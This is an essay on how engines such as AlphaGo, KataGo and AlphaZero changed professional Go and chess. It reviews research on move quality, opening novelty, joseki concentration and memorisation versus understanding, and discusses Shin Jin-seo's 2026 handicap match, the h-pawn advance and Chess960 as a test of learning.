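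These results show that the strongest move can be the wrong choice for a team with a weak player. They do not show that people learn more from such engines, because the weak player was Maia, a program that did not learn during the games. A coach also has a different aim from a teammate. An engine that always avoids positions its partner would misplay may help the partner win, but it could deprive a student of practice in those positions.

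## What professional Go took from engines

Engines changed how professional Go players open a game. The best-known change concerns the 3-3 point, the intersection three lines in from both edges of a corner. Players often start a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, one step further out along the diagonal. The opponent can then invade at 3-3 and will nearly always form a group there that can't be captured.

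### The early 3-3 invasion

Before 2017, professionals rarely invaded the corner at the 3-3 point early in the game. The invader gets roughly ten points of territory but has to crawl along the edge while the opponent builds a wall on the outside. Early on, most of the board in front of that wall is empty, so players thought the wall's influence was worth more than the corner. Teachers told students to wait until other stones had reduced the wall's value.

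The versions of AlphaGo that played in 2017 invaded much earlier and shortened the sequence. Traditionally, the invader then played two moves on the second line, and the opponent's answers made the wall solid. AlphaGo often skipped these moves and played elsewhere, which left a weakness in the wall. In May 2017 Ke Jie, then the top-ranked professional, tried the early invasion against AlphaGo and lost by half a point. Free engines soon gave the move good scores too, and it became an ordinary part of professional openings.

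Professionals now explain that the invader takes secure territory and can then move first somewhere else. The opponent's wall is useful only if it has open space, and the invader can play into that space. The wall also still has a weakness, so the opponent may even have to defend it.

Players worked out this explanation after seeing the engines' choices, but they can test it by putting the second-line moves back in and seeing whether the invader's score drops, or by adding stones in front of the wall and seeing when the invasion becomes a mistake. The old objection still holds in some positions, for example when the opponent already has stones that work well with the wall.

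### Measuring the quality of a move

To find out whether professionals play better than they used to, researchers have an engine score the moves in old and new games. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, defined the quality of a move as

quality = 100 − (win rate after the engine's move − win rate after the player's move)

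If KataGo gives the player a 55 per cent chance of winning after the engine's top move and 52 per cent after the player's move, the quality of the player's move is 100 minus the difference, or 97. Other studies use the difference itself, here 3 points, to measure the gap between the player and the engine.

Both versions treat the engine's evaluation as correct. That is reasonable for most professional games, but players can also score slightly better by choosing the move the engine rates highest when several are about equally good. The average gains in these studies are mostly below one point per move, so such choices could account for some of them.

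Win rates also exaggerate early mistakes. Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, the Go teacher whose students secretly used engines, explains this in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* White gets extra points for moving second. On an empty board, Vazquez Nuñez's computer gives White a 60 per cent chance of winning with 7.5 extra points and 44 per cent with 6.5, so one point changes White's chances by 16 percentage points. Once a player's chances have fallen to 10 per cent, losing another point hardly changes them.

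### Better moves after 2016

Shin and colleagues used KataGo to score 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, covering the first 60 moves of each game. The quality of play hardly changed for the first 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong engines in 2017.

In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) analysed the first 30 moves of 25,033 games from 2015 to 2019. They compared games before and after February 2017, when the free Go program Leela (not the chess engine) reached professional strength. Before then, the average move left a player's win rate 2.47 percentage points lower than the engine's choice would have. Afterwards, the gap was 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of about 30 per cent. Players also made fewer mistakes that lowered their win rate by ten points or more.

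Comparing earlier and later games cannot by itself show that engines caused the improvement. Choi and colleagues therefore compared China and South Korea, where AlphaGo had played its famous matches, with Japan, where there was less interest in engines. Players in the three countries had been about equally good in the opening. After February 2017, Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players. This difference probably understates the engines' effect, because Japanese professionals could use engines too. The evidence that they used engines less is indirect and comes partly from internet searches for "AlphaGo".

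Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, studied 1.3 million moves by South Korean professionals and compared players doing military service with those who were not. South Korean men serve for 18 to 24 months, mostly without access to a powerful computer. Players outside the army narrowed their gap to the engine after October 2017, when the free engine Leela Zero appeared, while those in the army showed no lasting improvement. But soldiers could play in a tournament at most once a month, so a lack of practice may also have held them back.

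In the same data, AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 made little difference for the next year and a half. Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned once they could see an engine's "reasoning processes" as well as its moves. Leela Zero showed them candidate moves, win rates and expected continuations, which are not reasons in the sense of plans or principles. But players could now enter any move and see how the engine would answer it, which they could not do with AlphaGo's published games. This difference may be enough to explain the delay.

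### New moves and fewer joseki

Shin and colleagues also measured how early each game became new. They found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their database, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that became new at move 10 scores 50. After 2016, games became new earlier, although the growing number of past games should have made this happen later.

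New moves also became better. The following table, calculated from the study's regression, gives average move quality in points of win rate, relative to familiar moves before engines.

| | Familiar moves | First new move of a game |
|---|---|---|
| Before strong engines | 0 | −0.61 |
| After strong engines | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Professionals who left known sequences used to play worse moves on average, but that difference has almost disappeared. Shin and colleagues suggest that engines encouraged players to explore, which may have improved their decisions, but they leave open whether the novelty caused the improvement.

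Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, found that professionals' corner play became less varied. They defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, and counted these patterns in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The most common pattern of the engine era made up about 0 per cent of play before 2017 and soon reached 18.7 per cent. The combined share of each year's four most common patterns rose from between 8 and 13 per cent to 37 per cent.

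The researchers also added up the squares of all the patterns' shares, a standard measure of concentration. The sum rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, as if players had gone from choosing among 200 equally popular patterns to choosing among 20.

More novelty and less variety are compatible because Shin and colleagues compare sequences on the whole board, while Choi and colleagues count patterns in single corners. If everyone chose from the same ten patterns, there would still be 10,000 ways to fill the four corners, and even more if players switched between corners partway through. A game can therefore combine familiar corner patterns into a new whole-board sequence.

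The best players changed most. In 2021, the ten leading patterns made up 66.8 per cent of the patterns started by players in the top tenth of the rankings and 52.6 per cent of those started by players in the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think top players are better able to work out how to continue after an engine's moves. However, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the study of early moves, found that weaker professionals improved the quality of their moves more. Both results can be true, since weaker players had more mistakes to remove and could improve without adopting the most popular joseki.

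The joseki study has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of engines from a change in fashion that would have happened anyway. The researchers rely instead on how stable the figures had been for about 15 years. The figures then moved so much and so suddenly that engines are by far the most likely cause of most of the change. The evidence that the new joseki are better balanced is weaker, because the researchers judged balance by an engine's win rates, and players had chosen these joseki by consulting engines.

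### Whether players understand or memorise

Vazquez Nuñez thinks most of the measured improvement comes from memorisation. In a typical tournament game, Vazquez Nuñez makes at most five to ten decisions before move 60 and otherwise plays memorised joseki. The essay argues that professionals have improved only in the moves before move 60, and not in the later stages that usually decide a game. If they understood the engines' openings, they would probably play the resulting positions better too.

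Shin and colleagues had tested whether memory could explain their results. The table shows what they found and how memory might explain it after all. The first three explanations come from Vazquez Nuñez's essay, and the last follows from the same argument.

| Test | Result | How memory could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the 40 per cent of moves that match the engine's choice | Quality still rose | Players also know the engine's other good moves |
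| Look at moves 21 to 50, when nearly every position is new | Quality still rose | The position in each corner is often familiar |
| Look only at replies to an opponent who has just departed from the engine's choice | Quality still rose | The opponent's move is often a well-known alternative |
| Add 600,000 engine moves to the record of earlier games | Novelty still rose | Familiar corners in a new combination count as new |

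One of Vazquez Nuñez's own practice games differed from all 80,000 games in a database by move 7, but up to move 36 both players had made only moves that were memorised for that part of the board. The tests are therefore evidence against players memorising whole games, which they hardly attempt, but not against their memorising corners. Choi and colleagues found that after 2017 players spent less time on the standard patterns and more on later moves, which also fits Vazquez Nuñez's account.

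The claim that improvement stops at move 60 has weaker support. It comes from the 2021 study of South Korean professionals, which counted each player's moves separately. The study found that the gap between professionals and the engine had narrowed in each player's first 50 moves but had not clearly changed in moves 51 to 140. A player's 50th move is about the 100th move of the game, so by this measure professionals improved well into the middle game.

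The 2023 study cites this result as its reason for examining only 60 moves, but it counts both players' moves together, so the two limits are easy to confuse. Vazquez Nuñez also wonders why professionals' scores are worst between moves 30 and 60, before the critical decisions. When both players' moves are counted, as is usual, that range is roughly moves 60 to 120, where the essay places those decisions.

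The studies disagree about how late in the game the gains extend. In 2023, Shin and colleagues divided the first 60 moves into blocks of ten and reported improvement up to move 50, but claimed none for moves 51 to 60. They used a different engine and studied professionals from many countries, which may explain the difference.

Choi and colleagues extended their 2021 analysis to move 180, comparing players under 28 with older ones. The younger players' extra gain averaged 0.209 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.053 over the first 180. Since each player makes half of the moves, the extra gain in a game that reached move 180 would total about 3.1 points by move 30 and 4.8 by move 180. About a third of it would come after move 30, spread across the remaining 150 moves.

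So Vazquez Nuñez is right that the gains are concentrated early and that nobody has found a clear improvement after about move 100. But win rates are a poor way to detect late improvement. When one side is already winning late in a game, a professional could save a point or two by playing better, and the win rate would hardly change. KataGo also estimates the score in points, so researchers could repeat the analysis without this problem.

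Even if all the gains came in the opening, memory would not be the only explanation. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim 2020), a preprint of the South Korean study, notes that stones interact less at the start. An engine's idea may therefore be easiest to understand in the opening, where a player can judge a corner without calculating fights elsewhere. Choi and colleagues add that openings repeat. A professional who plays 100 games against an engine sees similar opening moves in all of them, but meets a particular middle-game position only once. Repetition helps players memorise moves, but also lets them compare cases and notice what the good ones have in common.

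Players may also have had the most to gain in the opening, where they had relied on convention. The gap between players and engines was largest in the middle game, but much of that gap may come from calculation, which players can't copy from an engine. Replacing a bad opening habit is much easier.

A better test of understanding would measure how well players respond when an opponent departs from a modern joseki with a rare mistake. Players who had only memorised the joseki would often fail to punish the mistake, while those who understood the joseki should do better than professionals did in similar positions before 2017. The test would have to exclude mistakes that published engine variations commonly cover.

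### Changes beyond the opening

Professional style has also changed later in the game. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured how much of the board players leave unsettled (*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, 2026). They had KataGo predict who would own each point, added a stone at a random place, and recorded how the predictions changed for each group and contested area. After many repetitions, they linked the groups and areas whose predictions tended to change together, and used these links to calculate a single number for the position, called strategic tension. It is high when one move can affect several parts of the board at once.

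The average tension, added up over the first 200 moves, was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, rose from about 2008 and peaked between 2016 and 2019. It has since stayed above its 1980 to 2007 level. Professional games after 2016 had higher tension throughout than those from 2000 to 2015, so the change is not confined to memorised openings.

Beginners' games have more tension than masters' games, because beginners leave many weak groups on the board, so higher tension does not necessarily mean better play. Cerioli and colleagues also found that professionals make more errors as fights accumulate in the middle game. They suggest that people have learned to enter complex positions but still find them hard to handle.

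Something other than engines probably began the rise. Cerioli and colleagues connect its early start with programs such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006. But Choi and colleagues put the ratings of these programs below 2,000, compared with about 3,800 for the best human players, so professionals had little reason to copy them.

### Training with engines

Before engines, professionals reviewed their games together and argued about where they had gone wrong. In a 2021 interview that Choi and colleagues quote, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, said such discussions had become "almost meaningless". The engine now shows the win rate after each move. A fall from 60 to 40 per cent is an error, and one from 80 to 20 is a critical mistake. Shin called the help he got from this training limitless.

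Other leading players have said similar things about engines. Lee Sedol said after his 2016 match that AlphaGo had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right, and that he had to study Go more. He retired in 2019 because, he said, even the best human player now faced an opponent nobody could defeat. At the end of 2016, Ke Jie wrote that programs had shown that "humans are all wrong", but he expected players to reach a new level with the programs' help.

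Training with an engine gives players much better feedback, but the old discussions also produced reasons. A player who sees the win rate drop from 60 to 40 per cent knows where the mistake was, but not what to think differently next time. The player can find out by trying alternatives and following the engine's replies, or can just remember the recommended move. Vazquez Nuñez describes a constant temptation to stop thinking while the engine is on, but also knows players who have clearly used engines to improve. These are impressions from one part of the Go world, and a study of how players spend their time with an engine would be more informative than further averages over all professionals.

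### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. He started each game with two handicap stones. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 put this advantage at about 17 points in its report on the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

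He lost the first game heavily. For the second he chose a long modern joseki, known in Chinese as Mi's flying dagger, that grows out of the 3-3 invasion. It settles a large area early and leaves the engine less room to catch up. The plan worked in the opening, but he said afterwards that the pressure then grew and at one point he thought he was losing. He won by 4.5 points. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reports that no professional had beaten KataGo in an official game before.

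The world number one won the deciding game against KataGo by 11.5 points, without fierce middle-game fighting. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) puts his starting lead in that game at 18.5 points, with a 99 per cent chance of winning. That chance presumably assumes both sides play like KataGo, because he had lost the first game from the same start.

The Chinese report also explains why he avoided fights. When KataGo starts a fight or ignores a group that looks weak, a human opponent assumes that it has already found an answer. That assumption affects the person's confidence and choice of moves, so the safest course is to keep the position simple and protect the lead.

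The margins give a rough idea of the remaining gap. Based on the two reports' estimates of his starting lead, Shin Jin-seo lost about 12 points of it in the second game and 7 in the third, although KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Players who are ahead often give up a few points for safety, so part of this loss may have been deliberate. Three games are also too few to determine the right handicap, since a player with an even chance in each game would win at least two of three half the time. With no handicap, or with more time for KataGo, he would probably have lost the match.

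## What professional chess took from engines

The closest chess counterpart to Go's early 3-3 invasion is the advance of a rook's pawn towards a castled king. White pushes the pawn from h2 to h4 and h5, and sometimes to h6. In *A model Grunfeld for White*, Sadler calls this advance a well-known theme in modern chess, influenced by AlphaZero.

### The pawn on h6

Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, played the idea against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov in Stavanger in June 2019. Mamedyarov, playing Black, had castled, with pawns on f7, g6 and h7 and a bishop on g7. Carlsen let Black's queen take a pawn on a2 and pushed his h-pawn to h6 on moves 13, 14 and 15. The bishop retreated to h8, Carlsen advanced another pawn to e5, and Black's king on g8 then had no square to move to.

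| Neighbouring square | Why the king cannot move there |
|---|---|
| f8 | Black's rook is there |
| h8 | Black's bishop is there |
| f7 | A black pawn is there |
| h7 | A black pawn is there |
| g7 | White's pawn on h6 guards it |

Any check that Black can't block or answer with a capture is now checkmate. The bishop still protects g7, but White's pawn on e5 shuts it in. Black wants to challenge that pawn by pushing the f-pawn to f6, but this would open the diagonal from a2 to g8 for a check. In *When Magnus met AlphaZero*, Nielsen (2019) judged Black strategically lost despite being a pawn up and facing no immediate threat. Mamedyarov nevertheless drew after 46 moves.

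White gives up little by advancing the h-pawn, and Sadler describes three ways for Black to respond, each with a drawback. Black can stop the pawn by moving a pawn to h5, but this weakens the g5 square. Black can instead move the pawn to h6, but there it holds up White's pawn less firmly and White's bishop can attack it. If Black does nothing, White's pawn may reach h6, where it restricts Black's king and fixes Black's pawn on h7, which becomes a weakness in the endgame.

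That last point explains why the advance has value beyond attacking the king and can make sense even without queens on the board. In one of AlphaZero's test games, the players exchanged queens by move 13, White's pawn reached h6 on move 19, and White won.

### What *Game Changer* added

DeepMind published ten of AlphaZero's games in December 2017 and another 200 a year later, but players still had to interpret most of them themselves. For *Game Changer*, Sadler and Regan (2019) had access to many more games and to the team behind the program. According to Nielsen, they formed hypotheses about why AlphaZero plays as it does, asked for experiments, and tested their ideas with the team's help. The book devotes a full chapter to the rook's pawn.

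They also found that AlphaZero seems to value its king's mobility more than traditional engines do. Nielsen points out that this difference is bound to appear late in the game, because AlphaZero wins more often than it loses and a checkmated king can't move. But the statistics show the same pattern in the opening, where that objection has less force. They still don't show why AlphaZero chooses those positions. It might choose them for another feature that tends to come with a mobile king, and only changing the positions or the network could separate the two explanations.

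Carlsen made some unusual choices that fit this preference. Against Levon Aronian in Zagreb in 2019, he castled queenside in a position where White had always castled kingside. His king had more free squares than Aronian's, four to two, but less pawn cover. The game was a draw, and Nielsen says it would be bold to claim that the new plan was better.

Another borrowed idea shows that people can copy an engine's move without learning why the engine chose it. In a fast tie-break game against Wesley So, Carlsen used a pawn sacrifice from one of AlphaZero's training games. Nielsen calls the idea amazing, but explains that DeepMind had made AlphaZero play the opening moves and that the sacrifice was its best option in a position it rated poorly. Someone who saw only the sacrifice might conclude that AlphaZero rated the whole opening highly.

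AlphaZero's reputation for aggression has a similar weakness, because it rests largely on the first ten published games, many of which featured long-term sacrifices. As Black, AlphaZero also preferred the Berlin Defence, one of the most solid openings in chess.

### How far AlphaZero changed human play

At a press conference in June 2019, Carlsen said he had become "a very different player in terms of style", and he credited AlphaZero and the Russian grandmaster Daniil Dubov as inspirations. Nielsen, who led Carlsen's team of analysts, was well placed to know where Carlsen's ideas came from. But he was writing in a magazine from the publisher of *Game Changer*, and he chose games that illustrated the book's themes.

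McGourty (2017), in *Nepomniachtchi on London, Carlsen & AlphaZero*, reported that Ian Nepomniachtchi, who later played two world championship matches, was less impressed by AlphaZero than some of his colleagues were. Pushing the rook's pawn has remained popular, though. Lichess' *Shankland's AlphaZero Attack in the London System* describes a 2025 game in which the American grandmaster Sam Shankland had pushed his h-pawn deep into Black's position by move 10.

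Such examples don't show how much more often masters now play the move. A useful count must compare similar positions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 games reach a structure that suits the advance, and White plays it in 10 of them. If the structure later appears in 200 of 1,000 games and White plays the advance in 20, the advance has become twice as common, although players are no more likely to choose it when the structure arises.

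The count should also separate two plans. Players were pushing the h-pawn against castled kings long before AlphaZero, usually to exchange it on g6 and open a file for the rook. The other plan is to push the pawn to h6 and leave it there, which keeps the file closed. A rise after 2017 in only this second plan would be clearer evidence of AlphaZero's influence than a rise in h-pawn advances of every kind.

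Even then, AlphaZero's influence would be hard to separate from that of other engines. ChessBase's *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)* dates Leela to 2018, and Stockfish added a neural network in 2020. From then on, players could get similar advice at home without seeing any of AlphaZero's games. They could also have copied Carlsen. Knowing which players took up the plan first would help, especially if they were the ones who worked closely with the new engines.

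### Whether players became more accurate

Much as others did in Go, Anthony Strittmatter, Uwe Sunde and Dainis Zegners (2020) used an engine to measure the accuracy of moves by world champions and their opponents. They covered more than 24,000 games from 1890 to 2014, before AlphaZero appeared. Performance rose over the twentieth century, most steeply in the 1990s, when strong programs became available for home computers. The timing is consistent with engines having improved play, but databases of games and easier international travel also helped players in those years.

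Accuracy also depends on the kind of position. In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the engine Crafty to compare world champions, and found that José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average error. They warned that he tended to play simpler positions, and they tried to correct for this. A player who learns from AlphaZero to sacrifice pawns for a lasting initiative may reach harder positions, make larger errors and still win more games, because the opponent errs more.

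In *Training with AI* (2023), Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka studied the dedicated chess computers that went on sale in the 1970s and 1980s. The computers reached Western players earlier than players in the Soviet bloc, which gave the researchers a better way to study cause and effect. They found that the computers improved players' results by substituting for scarce human training partners, but players who trained with them did not learn to exploit the mistakes that people typically make.

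Those computers were weak opponents by today's standards, and people mainly played against them. Professionals now use engines mostly for analysis, so the size of the old effect is weak evidence about current training. The limitation may still apply, because an engine's principal variation contains the best replies and leaves out the mistakes a human opponent is likely to make.

### Memorised openings

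Before a game, professionals use engines to work out openings and then try to remember the results. Awonder Liang, an American grandmaster ranked about 25th in the world, describes this work in the interview *Awonder Liang on chess, statistics, AI and the pursuit of small gains* (Zhi, 2026). He reduces thousands of lines of analysis to a page or a few paragraphs. His notes may list which pieces to exchange, or resemble a flow chart that matches each plan for White with one for Black.

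Forgetting a line can hurt a player's results. Liang estimates that a player rated 50 points higher scores only about half a point more in a nine-round tournament. He thinks he lost at least ten or fifteen half points in 2025 that he could easily have saved, for reasons including missed tactics, poor sleep and forgotten preparation.

No one can prepare for everything. If the opponent has just two sensible replies at each of ten moves, there are already 1,024 lines. If the opponent has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the preparation at each move, the chance of still being in it after ten moves is 35 per cent, and after twenty it is 12 per cent. (These figures are invented, but real opponents leave the preparation on purpose.)

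In a column for ChessBase, the grandmaster Jonathan Speelman warns that an engine's favourable evaluation of a wild position may be correct but little help at the board if the opponent plays a move that the player has not analysed. Even if that move loses by force, the player still has to find out how.

In March 2026, TechSpot reported that a new generation of players deliberately chooses slightly inferior lines that are unfamiliar and hard for opponents to handle. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion, 18-year-old Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu answered a standard opening with a move that engines had long rated as flawed. Peter Leko, a former world championship challenger who was commentating, had not seen it for 25 years. Praggnanandhaa's opponent had to think for himself and lost the game.

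Engines can reduce or increase the variety of openings that players use. A 2019 essay in The New Atlantis argued that engines had added to understanding of chess but made it less creative and mysterious. However, once everyone knows the best lines, a second-best line becomes more useful because it can surprise an opponent. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by applying the measure of concentration used for joseki in Go to chess openings. They would need to calculate it separately for the first few moves and for later ones, because players might be choosing among more openings while following the known moves in each one for longer.

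Preparation also goes out of date. In *Carlsen On Lack Of Motivation, Classical Chess, New WC Formats & Family Life*, Carlsen says the work he did for his 2018 title match is now more or less useless because opponents mostly choose more forcing variations. He may still have kept general lessons from analysing the old lines.

### Winning and understanding

*Notes on Chess and AI*, an essay by a top player, rejects the idea that professionals ought to aim for understanding: "The goal of playing chess is to win chess games." On this view, a memorised win counts for as much as any other, which is true of tournament results. That doesn't make understanding unnecessary, since a player who leaves the memorised line has to win the rest of the game without memorised moves.

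Liang takes a similar position but sees a use for understanding. He believes that correctness is what matters, and calls understanding one of the "useful abstractions to help us remember what the engine says". A page of plans is easier to remember than thousands of moves, and it may also help when the opponent does something new. The plans must be predictive for both purposes, but they don't have to match how the engine reasoned.

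He also says that engines help him understand positions and structures much faster, if he puts in the time. He learns more in eight hours with an engine than in eight hours without one, but using one can make a player wrongly think that less work is needed. He thinks it is the player's job to work out why a move is correct.

In *Magnus Carlsen talks to Sal Khan* (McGourty, 2021), Carlsen told Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, that he understood chess more deeply than he had five or six years earlier, though sometimes "ignorance is bliss". AlphaZero appeared during that period, but Carlsen also gained several more years of elite experience, so either could have deepened his understanding. He added that some young players were not as good at the basics as his own generation and could benefit from studying classic games.

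These statements conflict less than they seem to, because players can understand more than they used to and still depend on memory for much of their advantage in the opening. We can't tell from players' own reports how much comes from understanding and how much from memory, since a player who has just followed a familiar engine line may feel that the moves are natural.

### Shuffled starting positions

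Chess960, also called Freestyle chess, removes most of the memorised material. It shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, with the king always between the rooks and the bishops on opposite colours, which gives 960 starting positions. The players learn the starting position shortly before the game.

The leading players competed in a series of Freestyle tournaments in 2025. The German grandmaster Vincent Keymer won the first, in Weissenhaus, where the reigning world champion, Gukesh, did not win a game. Carlsen won in Paris and Aronian in Las Vegas. The results suggest that success in standard chess doesn't carry over perfectly to Freestyle. They can't show what players learned from engines, because all the players had trained with engines and a general gain in understanding would have helped both sides.

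To detect such a gain, researchers would have to compare the quality of moves over time. Mainz hosted rapid Chess960 events for leading players from 2001 to 2009, before neural engines, and the Las Vegas event also used rapid games. An engine could score the first 15 moves of the games from Mainz and Las Vegas, and of standard rapid games from the same years. The figures below are invented and give the average loss per move in centipawns.

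| Type of game | 2001–2009 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 20 | 10 |
| Chess960, if players mainly memorised | 30 | 29 |
| Chess960, if players learned general ideas | 30 | 22 |

Even the last result would leave some doubt, since today's players may also calculate better or have more practice at Chess960. A narrower test could look at the advance of the rook's pawn. In the Carlsen–Mamedyarov position, the pawn on h6 is strong partly because White's pawn on e5 shuts in the bishop on h8. Researchers could compare Chess960 positions where a similar advance is possible, some with the bishop shut in and others where it can get out. Players who understood the idea would push the pawn mainly when the bishop was shut in, while players who were only following a fashion would push it about equally often in both cases.
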